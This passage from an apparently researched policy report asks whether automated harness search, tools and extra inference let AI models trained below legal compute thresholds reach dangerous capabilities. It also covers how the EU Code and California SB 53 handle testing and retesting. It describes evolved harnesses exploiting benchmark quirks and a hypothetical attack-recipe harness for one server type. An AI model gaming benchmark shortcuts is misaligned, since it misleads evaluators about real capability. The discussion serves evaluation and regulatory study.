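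ALFWorld consists of household chores in a simulated home that the agent explores through text. For a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters, the search produced a 503-line program that never called the model. Claude Opus 4.8, the proposer, had written a table of where 47 kinds of object are usually found, along with set procedures for heating, cooling and cleaning them. The program completed every task in the search set.

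It also completed 93% of the held-out tasks, because they follow the same rules. A held-out set can therefore fail to reveal overfitting if it shares the search set's peculiarities. LiveMath, a set of multiple-choice questions on research mathematics, has a similar flaw. In 21 of the 35 search questions, one option stated that another was correct but that a stronger result could be proved, and the option saying so was always the right answer. All three search methods found the pattern. With the resulting harness, the 0.8-billion-parameter model correctly answered all 53 test questions that had such an option, but only 22 of the other 71.

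*Bad Genius* (2026) likewise warns that a search can produce shortcuts that work across a whole benchmark. It proposes rerunning the evolved harness on altered versions of the same tasks to see whether the gain persists.

On CREATE, which rewards a large and varied set of creative answers, most of the gain came from extra inference. One evolved harness called its model 20 times per question. Giving the original harness the same compute recovered between 49% and all of the gain.

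The remainder was much larger on SWE-bench Verified, averaging 90% of the gain across five cases. This remainder is an upper limit on the general improvement, since the reviewers may have missed some shortcuts. Choosing the best of many harnesses also favours those that scored well by chance on the search tasks, and neither comparison corrects for that. In two of the five cases, the method found no overfitting or test-time scaling, yet the evolved harness did worse than the original on held-out tasks.

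### Moving a harness to new tasks and models

The most direct test of whether an improvement is general is to freeze the harness and run it on other tasks. In *Harness Compass*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) searched for harness edits using 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and tested the result on the other 450. Their method, HarnessCompass, rejects any edit that names a particular task, test or part of the code being repaired. It raised GPT-5.4's score on the held-out tasks from 51.6% to 60.4%, compared with 54.7% for Agentic Harness Engineering.

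Zhang and colleagues then gave the frozen harness to Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose held-out score rose from 70.2% to 73.6%. With 450 tasks, the gain for GPT-5.4 is too large to be explained by chance. However, GPT-5.4 started from a harness with one command tool, and both models had their reasoning mode off, which left plenty of room for improvement. The study did not compare the result with parallel sampling.

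A search score can be misleading. When one of their intermediate versions added the model's own complaints about the harness to the evidence, the score on the search tasks rose from 62% to 66%, but the held-out score fell from 58.4% to 55.8%. A later step, which merged edits more carefully, recovered the loss.

*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used long AI-research tasks scored from 0 to 1. In four rounds, Opus 4.8 adapted the Claude Code harness for LongCat-2.0, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, using three system-optimization tasks. The new instructions were quite general, such as trying a larger change when progress stalls and restoring the best version before finishing. The average score rose by 0.12 on those three tasks and by 0.06 on the other system-optimization tasks. GPT-5.5 gained 0.03 with the same harness. There was no clear gain on unrelated kinds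 of task.

The part of LongCat's gain that carried over to new tasks is about as large as the effect of switching between two existing harnesses. In the same study, Kimi K2.7 Code gained 0.055 when it was moved from Claude Code to its own developer's harness.

A search can also aim to lower cost. In *SoL-Pi*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) from NVIDIA and several universities searched across 535 task environments for ways to use fewer tokens. The four changes they kept include archiving long command outputs and combining an edit with the test that follows it. On EdgeBench, which they kept out of the search, GPT-5.6 Sol retained 94% of its score at two-thirds of the cost. Opus 5, which the search had never used, did the same with the harness unchanged.

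The savings came with some loss of capability. On 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, SoL-Pi cost 26% less than the harness it was based on but solved 15 of them instead of 18. Some versions with only one of the four changes scored higher than the original harness on EdgeBench, but Liu and colleagues picked the best one after seeing the scores, so part of its advantage may be luck.

Gains on one benchmark often fail to transfer to another. *Harmony Harness* (2026) tested harnesses on two benchmarks that require working, secure code. Harnesses that Meta-Harness produced on one benchmark lowered the score on the other, from 42.9 to 39.3 in one direction and from 46.7 to 36.7 in the other. The paper's own method, which stores general and benchmark-specific changes separately and transfers only the general ones, raised the same starting scores to 57.1 and 70.0.

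### Why strong harnesses are hard to improve

Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TransHarness*, explain the difficulty with a simple formula. Let p be the success rate before the change, r the share of failures that the new harness turns into successes, and q the share of successes that it turns into failures. Then:

- change in success rate = (1 − p) × r − p × q

As the success rate p rises, an edit has fewer failures to fix and more successes to spoil. If p is 54%, roughly where GLM-5.3 began with Xu's 49-line harness, an edit helps as long as q, the share of successes it spoils, is below 85% of r, the share of failures it fixes. If p is 73%, q has to be below 37% of r.

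They tested four methods on DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 programming tasks, with a DeepSeek model that already scored 73.2%. The search used tasks from SWE-bench Pro instead. Self-Harness is the method with two task sets described earlier, and RRSI is another recent method designed to limit overfitting. The figures are percentage points, rounded separately:

| Method | Gained from failures | Lost from successes | Net change |
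|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness | 12.7 | 16.8 | −4.1 |
| Self-Harness | 13.3 | 13.0 | +0.3 |
| RRSI | 11.5 | 11.2 | +0.3 |
| TransHarness | 13.0 | 9.7 | +3.2 |

All four fixed about the same number of failures and differed mainly in how many successes they turned into failures. Some tasks would have switched between success and failure even with the same harness, because a model does not succeed at the same tasks every time. TransHarness gives advice only when certain events occur during a task, and prompts the model to check its work against the requirements. It raised scores by 1 to 8 points in all twelve combinations of model, harness and benchmark tested. But for its highest-scoring combination on DeepSWE, the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from −2.4 to 8.8, so there may be no gain.

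Weaker starting points leave more room for improvement. *VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) used 110 programming tasks for the search, 50 to choose a harness and 108 for the final test. Ordinary Meta-Harness raised Qwen3.8-27B from 34.0% to 39.2%. The VERSE method, which lets the proposer try an edit on a few tasks before submitting it, reached 42.3%. On newer tasks in five programming languages, it scored 37.7%, compared with 29.3% for the best method without VERSE. *Raven* (2026) also reports held-out gains on all seven benchmarks it covers, using a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. Its test tasks come from the same benchmarks as its search tasks, so shortcuts that work on both could have contributed to the gains.

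These results are compatible with Wang, Zhu and colleagues' finding of no gain, because that study used only 10 tasks to choose a harness and 34 to test it. A search starting from a bare harness can probably add 3 to 9 points on new tasks of the same kind. Xu's gain of about 5 points for the two stronger models falls in that range. For a strong model in a good harness, the likely gain is between nothing and a few points.

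Even a small gain could matter for a model close to a threshold. At the rate in the earlier HotpotQA estimate, a 3-point gain is equivalent to using about 1.6 times the training compute, and a 9-point gain to using about 4 times. The example model just below the EU threshold would need 1.7 times its training compute to reach it.

### What each source of gain means for regulation

Regulators need not worry about a harness that recognises a badly written answer option, because it gives nobody a new ability. But they have reason to distrust published gains measured on the search tasks, because an official who took LiveMath scores at face value would wrongly conclude that a 0.8-billion-parameter model had become good at research mathematics.

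Gains from extra inference are real, but the user pays for them on every task. In Xu's experiment, an attempt by GLM-5.3 cost a little under $1, so making five attempts instead of one adds nearly $4 per task. After about 80 tasks, the added cost exceeds the $290 Xu spent on the entire harness search. A well-funded attacker who needs to succeed only once may not mind the expense. Repeated attempts are most useful when success is easy to recognise, as it usually is for someone trying to break into a computer. Parallel sampling added 14 points on Terminal-Bench when the method could see the test results, but only 4 when the model had to judge for itself. The gain from repeated attempts requires no harness search and is available as soon as the model is, so testers can look for it by allowing several attempts.

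General improvements are the most serious problem for a compute threshold. Anyone with the code can copy them at almost no cost and use them with other models, as Zhang and colleagues did with Sonnet 4.6. Those models may include small ones whose developers have no duty to test them. The gains that carry over have been modest so far, and a company or criminal group that already uses a good harness has less to gain.

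A narrow improvement can still be dangerous if the task is dangerous. Ding and colleagues count ALFWorld's fixed recipes as overfitting because they depend on the rules of one simulated home. A harness with equally specific recipes for attacking one widely used type of server would fail most tests of general ability, but it would work wherever that server is in use. It might not need a capable model when it runs, since the proposer has already put the knowledge into the code. An average score on new kinds of task would not measure this threat, so testers would need to run the harness search on the dangerous task itself, with the sort of feedback an attacker would have.

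## Whether training compute still limits what a scaffold can reach

A gain of a few points can carry a model past a capability threshold it has nearly reached. Compute thresholds would be much less effective if a scaffold could do the same for a model trained with a tenth or a thousandth of the compute, because many more developers could then build a highly capable system without having to notify anyone. The best-known argument that this may happen comes from Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, and concerns inference compute, which a scaffold can use in large amounts.

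### Ord's argument

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, begins with reports that ever larger pre-training runs were bringing only modest gains. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, meanwhile, did better the longer they worked on a problem. If inference can stand in for training, a model's training compute no longer shows how capable it can become. Ord suggests a rule of thumb for converting one into the other:

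- effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of training compute + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference compute

Suppose someone gives a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP 10,000 times the usual inference compute. Those four extra orders of magnitude are equivalent to 2.8 orders of magnitude of training compute, so the model should perform like one trained with about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which Ord rounds up to 10²⁷. That is well above California's threshold, even though the model's actual training compute is a tenth of the EU threshold.

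Nobody could afford to make every answer 10,000 times as long, but someone might do it for a few important requests. If a model with 100 billion parameters normally answers in 1,000 tokens, an answer that long takes about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, one five-millionth of the EU threshold. Ord thinks the main limitation is that many techniques reach a plateau where more inference stops helping, and that getting past it takes substantial research. But that research was moving quickly, and OpenAI's o3 had already made use of 10,000 times as much compute as the small reasoning model o1-mini.

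Ord also argues that the outputs of extra inference can train better models, as they did for DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero. Its neural network, which judged positions without looking ahead, played 25,000 games against itself with the help of a search program that looked many moves ahead. The search made the play stronger but used much more compute. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the results of the search, combined the improved network with the same search, and repeated the cycle. After 40 days, the network alone played at about the level of a human professional. A language model could similarly reason at length, learn to give the same answers directly, and repeat the process.

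EU rules count the compute used to generate training data, so a large cycle of this kind could push a model over the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, though a small one might not. The earlier estimate for Xu's harness search with GLM-5.3, plus training on all its traces, was 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A thousand such rounds would use 1.5% of the threshold. Nobody knows whether the gains would continue over that many rounds. Most tasks have no test of success as reliable as the rules that decide who has won a game of Go.

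*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), a revised version from October 2025, is more cautious. It speaks only of complicating the strategy of compute thresholds, whereas the first version spoke of "breaking" it. Models trained with a lot of compute can also benefit from extra inference, so the most capable models will probably still be among them. Ord also notes that no laboratory is known to have made the training cycle work for language models. But the revision adds a warning that someone who wants to misuse a model may have more to choose from if they need only a few good answers, for instance about biological weapons.

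### How far inference can replace training

Ord's exchange rate draws on *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference*, which Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson wrote for Epoch AI in 2023. They examined five techniques, including tree search and repeated sampling, and estimated how much training compute a developer could save by using more inference for the same performance:

| Kind of task | Increase in inference compute | Reduction in training compute |
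|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that don't depend on specific facts | 10 to 100 times | about 10 times |
| Tasks that involve reasoning in steps or split into easier parts | 100 to 1,000 times | about 100 times |
| Tasks where checking an answer is cheap and many attempts are possible | 100,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

Only the last kind of task allows the thousandfold saving in Ord's example, and the saving requires at least 100,000 times the inference compute rather than 10,000. Villalobos and Atkinson have low confidence in this estimate. They extrapolated coding results well beyond the available data, and extra attempts eventually stopped helping on an easier set of maths problems. They mention hacking as a task that might qualify.

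L-shaped curves can describe the trade-off between training and inference compute. On a chart with training compute along the bottom and inference compute up the side, each curve joins the combinations that produce the same score. Around the bend, more inference can make up for less training. To the left, the curve becomes nearly vertical, because below some amount of training compute no amount of inference achieves the score. To the right, it is nearly flat, because even a very well-trained model needs some inference. A compute threshold depends on the vertical part, where training compute limits performance.

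Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, looked for such limits in recent models. The analysis was a fellowship project at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. If Ord's example were realistic, a model that complied with this ban could perform like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. Ruiloba Portilla combined public test results from the company Artificial Analysis with estimates of training compute, grouped the results by training compute and by the number of tokens the models produced, and averaged the ten best scores in each group.

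On all four benchmarks, scores rose with the number of tokens and then levelled off. Models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget. Models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, while those trained with about 10²⁵ needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that using one order of magnitude less training compute requires about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference. The GPQA Diamond token counts differ by a factor of about 14, or 1.2 orders of magnitude, which is slightly less than 1.4 (a factor of 25).

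Ord's rule implies an exchange rate of about 1.4 (1 / 0.7), which matches the GPQA comparison. However, the GPQA comparison spans only one order of magnitude of training compute before the scores level off, while Ord's example requires the same rate to hold across three.

Token counts may overstate how much inference compute is needed to substitute for training compute, because smaller models use less compute per token. If the model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP has a third as many active parameters as the larger model, producing 14 times as many tokens takes only about five times the compute. The models also differ in age and developer, so some of the differences between groups may reflect better training methods. The analysis leaves out repeated sampling with selection, the technique for which Villalobos and Atkinson found the largest savings.

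Newer models also score higher with the same number of tokens, and on most benchmarks they can use more tokens before their scores level off. The cost of reaching a given score on Artificial Analysis's main index has fallen by a median factor of 73 a year, although the estimate varies widely with the method. At that rate, a 14-fold difference in cost would disappear in about seven months. In a reply to Ord, Epoch AI likewise argues that the cost of reaching a given capability falls too quickly to be a lasting burden.

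A newer model trained below a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP can match older ones trained far above it, even without a special scaffold. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025 and trained with about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, scores 139.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, both from earlier that year, score 137.2 and 138.7. The margins of error overlap, so the three models are roughly tied. Yet by Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-4.5 took about 13 times as much compute to train as gpt-oss-120b, and Grok 3 took about 93 times as much. Training compute is therefore more useful for comparing models of the same generation than for predicting what models trained below the threshold will ever be able to do.

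### What tools and information add

A scaffold can always use its budget for longer reasoning or more attempts, so it should be able to do at least as well as the inference studies suggest. It can also supply things that more reasoning cannot, such as specific facts found with a search tool. Villalobos and Atkinson's estimate for ordinary language tasks excludes tasks that depend on such facts.

Two DeepSeek models show where a scaffold might make up for less training compute. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, V4-Flash performs comparably to the larger V4-Pro on reasoning tasks when it has a larger thinking budget. By the usual formula, Flash's pre-training took about a quarter as much compute as Pro's. But Flash still trails Pro on tests of knowledge and on the hardest agent tasks. A search tool could supply much of the missing knowledge. It is harder to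 see how a tool would close the gap on the agent tasks, where the model has to choose what to look up and detect when something has gone wrong.

Tools can also replace a skill the model lacks, as GPT-5.6 Terra's symbol-comparing program did in ARC-AGI-3. The household program from Ding and colleagues' study never called its small model, so that model's training compute could not limit the result. A threshold applied only to the small model would have missed Claude Opus 4.8, the source of the ability.

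For most tasks, though, the model still has to use what the scaffold provides, and the Qwen models that Valente first tried in Ark often could not.

### A fixed open model does legal work

Hugging Face's *Don't Train the Model, Evolve the Harness* (2026) describes a harness search for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose weights anyone can download. The tasks came from a benchmark by Harvey, a legal AI company. In each task, the agent receives documents, such as contracts, emails and spreadsheets, and must produce a finished piece of work, such as a memo or a draft agreement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judges the work against an average of about 63 criteria per task.

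Hugging Face used the Meta-Harness loop, in which Claude Opus 4.8 proposed new versions of the harness, adding one mechanism at a time. The system kept a new version only if it scored at least one point higher on 24 search tasks. The score was mainly the share of criteria passed, with a bonus for complete tasks and a small penalty for using more tokens. On 100 held-out tasks, the final harness raised the share of criteria passed from 63.4% to 80.1%, but the share of tasks on which the agent met every criterion rose only from 0% to 5.0%.

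An agent can meet most individual criteria and still complete few tasks. If it had an independent 80% chance of meeting each of a task's 63 criteria, it would complete fewer than one such task in a million. It would need a 98.9% chance on each criterion to have an even chance of completing the task. The actual completion rate is much higher than one in a million because failures cluster in some tasks.

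Much of the gain came from delivering work the model had already done. The judge reads only files saved in the right place under the exact name requested, and the model often saved its files elsewhere. A mechanism that corrected this produced the largest single improvement, raising the share of criteria met on the search tasks from 72.8% to 79.2%. The model also wrote some long documents in several parts, each overwriting the one before. Reassembling the parts of one power purchase agreement raised its score from 38.5% to 91.2%.

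Repairs like these eventually stopped helping. On one tax task, the model missed about 30 of 107 criteria in every attempt, mostly because its calculations lacked depth and its citations were imprecise. A better prompt might help it meet some of these criteria, but Hugging Face expects that the base model will at some point have to do the substantive work itself.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 5.0% of tasks, compared with 4.2% for Claude Opus 4.6, 5.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 7.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 13.3% for Claude Fable 5. These scores are not from the same 100 tasks, and the experiment did not search for better harnesses for the Claude models. Five successes in 100 tasks are also compatible with a true rate of about 2 to 11%. The result shows that a better harness can bring an open model close to some leading closed models on this benchmark, but not that the open model would remain close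 if the closed models had equally good harnesses.

### Which side of each threshold the model is on

DeepSeek (2026) gives V4-Pro's size in its official documentation but not its training compute. The compute can be estimated from two figures in the technical report, the model's 49 billion active parameters and the 33 trillion tokens it was pre-trained on.

- 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

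This estimate is only 3% below the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and it leaves out post-training. DeepSeek first trained separate expert models for areas such as mathematics, coding and agent work, then trained a single model to learn from them. If the compute that counts from this process is more than about 3% of pre-training compute, the total exceeds the threshold. That seems likely, but the formula is approximate and the EU accepts a 30% margin of error, so the public figures are not enough to be sure.

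The other thresholds are easier to apply. V4-Pro is far above the EU's 10²³ FLOP indicator for general-purpose models. Its training compute is roughly a tenth of the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in California, New York and Illinois. V4-Flash, at about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP before post-training, is well below both higher thresholds.

Anthropic does not publish training compute for its models. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that the older Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 took 5 × 10²⁵ and 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. If the 4.6 versions took similar amounts, the harness helped V4-Pro roughly match models trained with 5 to 15 times as much compute. That supports the claim that a scaffold can let a model below a state threshold match one above it, at least on one benchmark and when only the weaker model has an optimized harness.

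### Whether strong or weak models gain more

A good scaffold narrows the capability gap between models on either side of a compute threshold if it helps weak models most, and widens the gap if it helps strong models most. In the second case, the most capable agents are even more likely to contain a model above the threshold.

Weak models have more failures for a scaffold to fix. In the Meta-Harness study, the search added more than twice as many points for Claude Haiku 4.5 as for Opus 4.6. On Starace's easier GAIA questions, the choice of scaffold mattered far more for Haiku than for Opus 4.7.

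But weak models may also gain less than strong ones, as Xu's did. On Starace's harder questions, the choice of scaffold mattered about as much for Opus as for Haiku. Which model gains more can also depend on whether one compares points or percentages. In ARC-AGI-3, Opus 4.8 gained twice as many points as GPT-5.6 Terra from adapting its own harness, but each improved by about 80%.

The effect of extra inference is just as mixed. Ruiloba Portilla compared gpt-oss-120b with the smaller gpt-oss-20b, which took about a ninth as much compute to train. On SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, the larger model gained about five times as much from the same proportional increase in tokens. On the agent benchmark tau2-bench, the smaller model gained more. These estimates are rough because they come from only two reasoning-effort settings per model, but the larger model generally gained more on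 harder benchmarks. In the Self-Harness study, the same model had the smallest gain on one benchmark and the largest on another.

The legal experiment allows a more direct comparison. Hugging Face moved one of the intermediate harnesses, unchanged, from V4-Pro to V4-Flash. Flash gained 14.4 points, about as much as Pro had gained from the same version, so the harness made the smaller model much more useful but did not close the gap between them. Nemotron-3 Ultra, from a different model family, gained only 0.4 points. Repairs to its tool calls helped, but instructions written for DeepSeek's model made it worse at tasks it could already complete.

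Scaffolds may add the most when a model can do the separate parts of a task but often fails to combine them, which would explain most of these results. Strong models already complete easy tasks, and weak models cannot do the parts of hard ones, so a scaffold helps little in either case. If this is right, a scaffold for a difficult new task will help frontier models first. As training improves, more models below the threshold will be able to do the parts, and the same scaffold could then help them too.

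### Why defenders keep the threshold

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written soon after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, defends thresholds as a first filter, much as Heim and Koessler do. New dangerous abilities will probably appear first in the models trained with the most compute. Without a threshold, regulators would have to require expensive tests of every new model, which many start-ups, unlike large companies, could not afford. Alternatives such as the number of users are less closely related to capability, and regulators often cannot measure them until after release.

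Transformer accepts that reasoning models such as o1 weaken the link between training compute and capability, and suggests that lawmakers adjust the threshold. In his revised argument, Ord also does not abandon thresholds, and he mentions a lower one for models trained to use extra inference. The law firm Quinn Emanuel notes that the European Commission considers training compute an imperfect proxy but the most suitable one at present.

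The defence of compute thresholds is that they still select the models on which people will build the strongest scaffolded systems. The evidence mostly supports this for models of the same generation. Ruiloba Portilla found that models trained with more compute scored higher at every token budget, and V4-Flash did not catch up with V4-Pro when both had the same harness. A regulator looking for the most capable agents would do well to start with the models trained with the most compute.

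This defence leaves open who is responsible for what a downstream developer builds. Even when a threshold covers a frontier model's developer, neither that developer nor a regulator will necessarily learn that someone else's harness has made the model more capable. Hugging Face spent roughly $3,000 on evaluations during its search and then published the harness code. Anyone can now combine that code with V4-Flash, and that model would not trigger duties for anyone under the three state laws.

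Transformer's argument is also about where dangerous abilities first appear, and it deliberately leaves aside how to deal with them once smaller models acquire them. Better harnesses could give smaller models those abilities sooner. The article proposes raising the threshold whenever a new generation of models proves harmless in testing. That would be safe only if a better harness, built later by someone else, could not make those models dangerous.

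## Whether testing by the model's developer can cover gains found later

A compute threshold can deal with scaffolds by triggering testing duties. If developers whose models cross the threshold must test them in strong scaffolds, allow for better scaffolds, and retest when those appear, regulators may learn of capability gains that added nothing to training compute. The EU has set out such duties in some detail, while California leaves most of the details to the companies.

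### The EU's testing standard

The EU AI Office's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives practical instructions for evaluating models with systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators will presume that a provider who follows the Code complies with the EU AI Act, which is a strong reason to sign. The chairs who drafted the safety chapter assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, according to a statement in ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

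The Code requires signatories to use "at least state-of-the-art" elicitation, and lists scaffolding, tools, prompts, fine-tuning and extra inference compute among the methods. Testers must at least match the elicitation skills of the people who might misuse the model. They must also test the model as people are likely to use it, with equivalent scaffolds and tools. This includes the ways similar models are used in existing products, if the provider knows of those products and cannot rule out a similar use of its own model, so a successful harness for one company's model can become part of the test for another's.

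The Code defines the state of the art as going beyond best practice, so the standard rises as methods improve. Automated harness search was rare when the Code appeared in July 2025. By 2026, Xu could run one for $290 in less than a day, well within the 20 working days that the Code treats as suitable for most evaluations. It is now hard for a provider to justify leaving such a search out of its tests for a dangerous ability. Leaving out some commercial products is easier to justify, since METR found that its own general scaffolds did about as well.

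The elicitation rules do not quantify the effort that testers should expect from an attacker, but the Code's separate rules on protecting model weights describe a group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. That budget could pay for more than 3,000 searches at Xu's price, far more than any of the studies described earlier ran.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (November 2025) compared eight companies' reports with the Code's standard. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, it noted that cybersecurity tests had flexible token limits and that some tests related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons counted as passed if any of five attempts succeeded. Both methods give the model more inference compute, but neither improves the scaffold.

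### Safety margins and retesting

Under the Code, a provider divides each major risk into tiers based on what a model can do. At least one tier must be above the model's present level. When the provider decides whether the risk is acceptable, it must leave a safety margin for "capability improvements after the time of assessment" and for capabilities that its tests missed. The Code does not specify how large the margin should be.

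The right margin depends on how thorough the tests were. Suppose a provider sets its next tier at 60% success on a set of attack tasks, and its model scores 52% in a good harness with many attempts allowed. The studies described earlier suggest that a harness search would add a few points at most, so the 8-point margin is probably enough for that kind of gain. If the 52% came from a bare harness with one attempt per task, the same margin would be much too small, because a search could add 3 to 9 points and repeated attempts added 14 on Terminal-Bench when the method could see the test results.

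Before release, the provider must send the AI Office a Model Report that explains its margins and how it elicited the model's capabilities. The report must also list the foreseeable conditions under which the provider's conclusion would no longer hold. A provider could name a score, such as 60% on those attack tasks in anyone's harness. If someone reached it, the provider would have to update the report. Without such a figure, the provider has to judge whether a new harness has "materially undermined" its conclusion. The Code's examples of what may do so include access to more tools, more inference compute, and changes in how people build the model into larger systems.

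The deadline depends on what prompted the update:

| What has happened | When the provider must update its report |
|---|---|
| The provider releases a deliberate change to the model that undermines its earlier conclusion | Before the change reaches the market |
| The provider learns of another reason for an update, such as an outsider's harness | Within a reasonable time |
| The model is among the provider's most capable, and no particular event has occurred | At least every six months, with some exceptions |

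A new harness could count as a deliberate change to the model, because the Code's glossary treats "versions with access to different tools" as versions of a model. A provider that gives its own coding agent powerful new tools may therefore have to reassess the risks first. The six-month update does not apply if the model's capabilities and its available tools and computing resources have not changed. It is less clear whether a better harness built by someone else counts as such a change.

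The provider must also monitor the model for as long as it remains on the market. The Code suggests watching software repositories, public forums and leaderboards. It also requires the provider to give enough independent evaluators free access, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe to one already assessed. That exception could delay the response to a new harness. A provider can use an older model as a safe reference for a newer one that scores no higher and has no known differences that would materially increase the risk. If a new harness shows that the older model was not safe, the provider has up to six months to find another reference or meet the full requirements for the newer model.

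Models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. A new harness for those models may appear well before their first full assessment is due.

### What California asks for

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities, how they review their assessments before release and how they use outside testers. They must review the framework every year. The bill sets no standard for elicitation and requires no safety margin.

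The state's Attorney General can seek a civil penalty if a developer does not follow its framework. A developer that promises in its framework to test models in the best available scaffolds is therefore legally bound to do so. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists full elicitation as common to developers' policies, so many frameworks probably contain some such promise. But developers choose the wording, and a promise to use "appropriate" methods would be hard to enforce.

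SB 53 does not specifically require a new assessment when an outsider builds a better harness. The annual review covers the framework rather than each model, and an outsider's harness does not trigger a new transparency report. If somebody used the harness to cause a catastrophe to which the model materially contributed, the developer would have to report the incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

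The law does more to address harnesses that a developer keeps for itself. A large developer's framework must cover catastrophic risks from using its models internally, and the developer must send the state a summary of any assessments of those risks, normally every three months. Officials could learn from these summaries about an unusually powerful private harness, provided that the developer assesses the model in that harness.

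Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe the law's approach as trusting companies to design their safety practices while giving the government the means to verify their claims. They also write that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models. Without an agreed standard, an official who reads that a model passed its tests cannot easily judge whether the scaffold was good enough for the result to be informative.

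### An argument from inside a frontier laboratory

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), that testing before release will become less reliable as more progress comes from outside the model. They call this progress "non-model gains" and describe three main kinds.

Inference gains come from giving a model more computation when it runs. For example, Qwen3-4B, a model with about four billion parameters, matched larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini after a new technique combined its attempts. DeepSeek-V3.2 used 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens as the generally stronger Gemini 3 and beat it on several benchmarks. Such gains bring open-weight models closer to the best closed ones. This matters because developers of open-weight models have fewer ways to prevent misuse.

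Systems gain is slightly broader than the scaffold gains discussed so far because it also includes gains from tools and from fine-tuning for a narrow purpose. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that most products built on models add nothing important to what the best systems can do. Their main exception is Big Sleep, which gave a Google model a code browser and a debugger and became the first language-model agent to find a previously unknown software vulnerability. Google built Big Sleep itself, but outside groups have built similar systems, and anyone can copy a scaffold once somebody publishes its design.

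Asset gain comes from combining a model with something its developer does not have, such as classified data, secret software flaws or a government's weapons expertise. The developer cannot test for this gain without help from whoever holds the asset. Goemans and colleagues cite evidence that the gains could be large: Davidson and colleagues found that specialised data can improve a model as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute. However, nobody has published a comparable figure for secret data.

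They also expect gains from putting models in robots, from models that keep learning after release, and from large numbers of AI systems interacting.

Goemans and colleagues use the term model-level governance for rules and safeguards based on what a model itself can do. They identify three ways for it to fail:

- Elicitation failure: the developer finds it harder to discover what people will be able to do with the model.
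- Mitigation failure: the developer discovers a dangerous ability but finds it harder to control.
- Overhang cost: missing an ability is expected to do more harm than before.

The paper focuses on elicitation failure. It proposes asking "what capabilities can an actor with given resources elicit over a given timespan?" instead of searching for a model's absolute limit, which is becoming too expensive to find. A developer might estimate what a small criminal group could achieve in six months, then give its testers comparable money and skills. The Code similarly requires testers to match the people who might misuse a model, but the paper's approach makes the time and resources explicit.

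The standard has a weakness that follows from the paper's point about copying. A small criminal group can download a harness that a company or university spent months developing, so testers who assume the group works alone will underestimate what it can do. They need to estimate the best harness that anyone is likely to publish during that period, then ask what the group could do with it.

Goemans and colleagues propose reassessing released models whenever a new technique appears, to catch gains that testers did not foresee. Developers would watch agent leaderboards such as those for GAIA and SWE-bench, along with GitHub, research papers and social media, and would share information about threats with other organisations. The EU Code already suggests much of this. Goemans and colleagues add forecasting, so that developers can estimate gains before anyone demonstrates them, but consider it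 more promising for inference, where researchers have begun to find regular patterns, than for scaffolds.

Goemans and colleagues respond to the objection that the underlying model still limits what any scaffold can achieve, so regulators should keep focusing on models. They accept that most impressive systems use frontier models or something close to them, but reply that as weaker models become more useful, more people can do dangerous things even if the best systems stay ahead. DeepSeek's V4-Flash fits both points, since it improved with V4-Pro's harness but did not catch up. Whether such gains matter for safety depends on whether they include a dangerous ability. The paper does not measure this, but calls for better measurements.

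The other objection is that governing companies, deployed systems, agents and cloud providers is premature or unworkable. Goemans and colleagues concede that these approaches face serious legal, technical and commercial obstacles. They still want to prepare them now to supplement model testing, because waiting until testing has clearly failed would leave society unprotected while these approaches are developed.

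### When outsiders get more from a model

Poetiq, a small AI company, is one of the clearest examples of an outsider improving on a developer's results. In late 2025, it built a system around Google's Gemini 3 Pro for ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. According to The Decoder, the system runs the code the model writes, checks the result and fixes errors, then combines several independent runs.

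ARC Prize (2025), which runs the benchmark, verified that Poetiq's system raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%. The cost per puzzle rose about 38-fold, from $0.81 to about $31, so much of the improvement probably came from extra inference. Poetiq also reported similar accuracy with Claude Opus 4.5 at about $60 per puzzle, compared with 37.6% at $2.20 for Opus alone.

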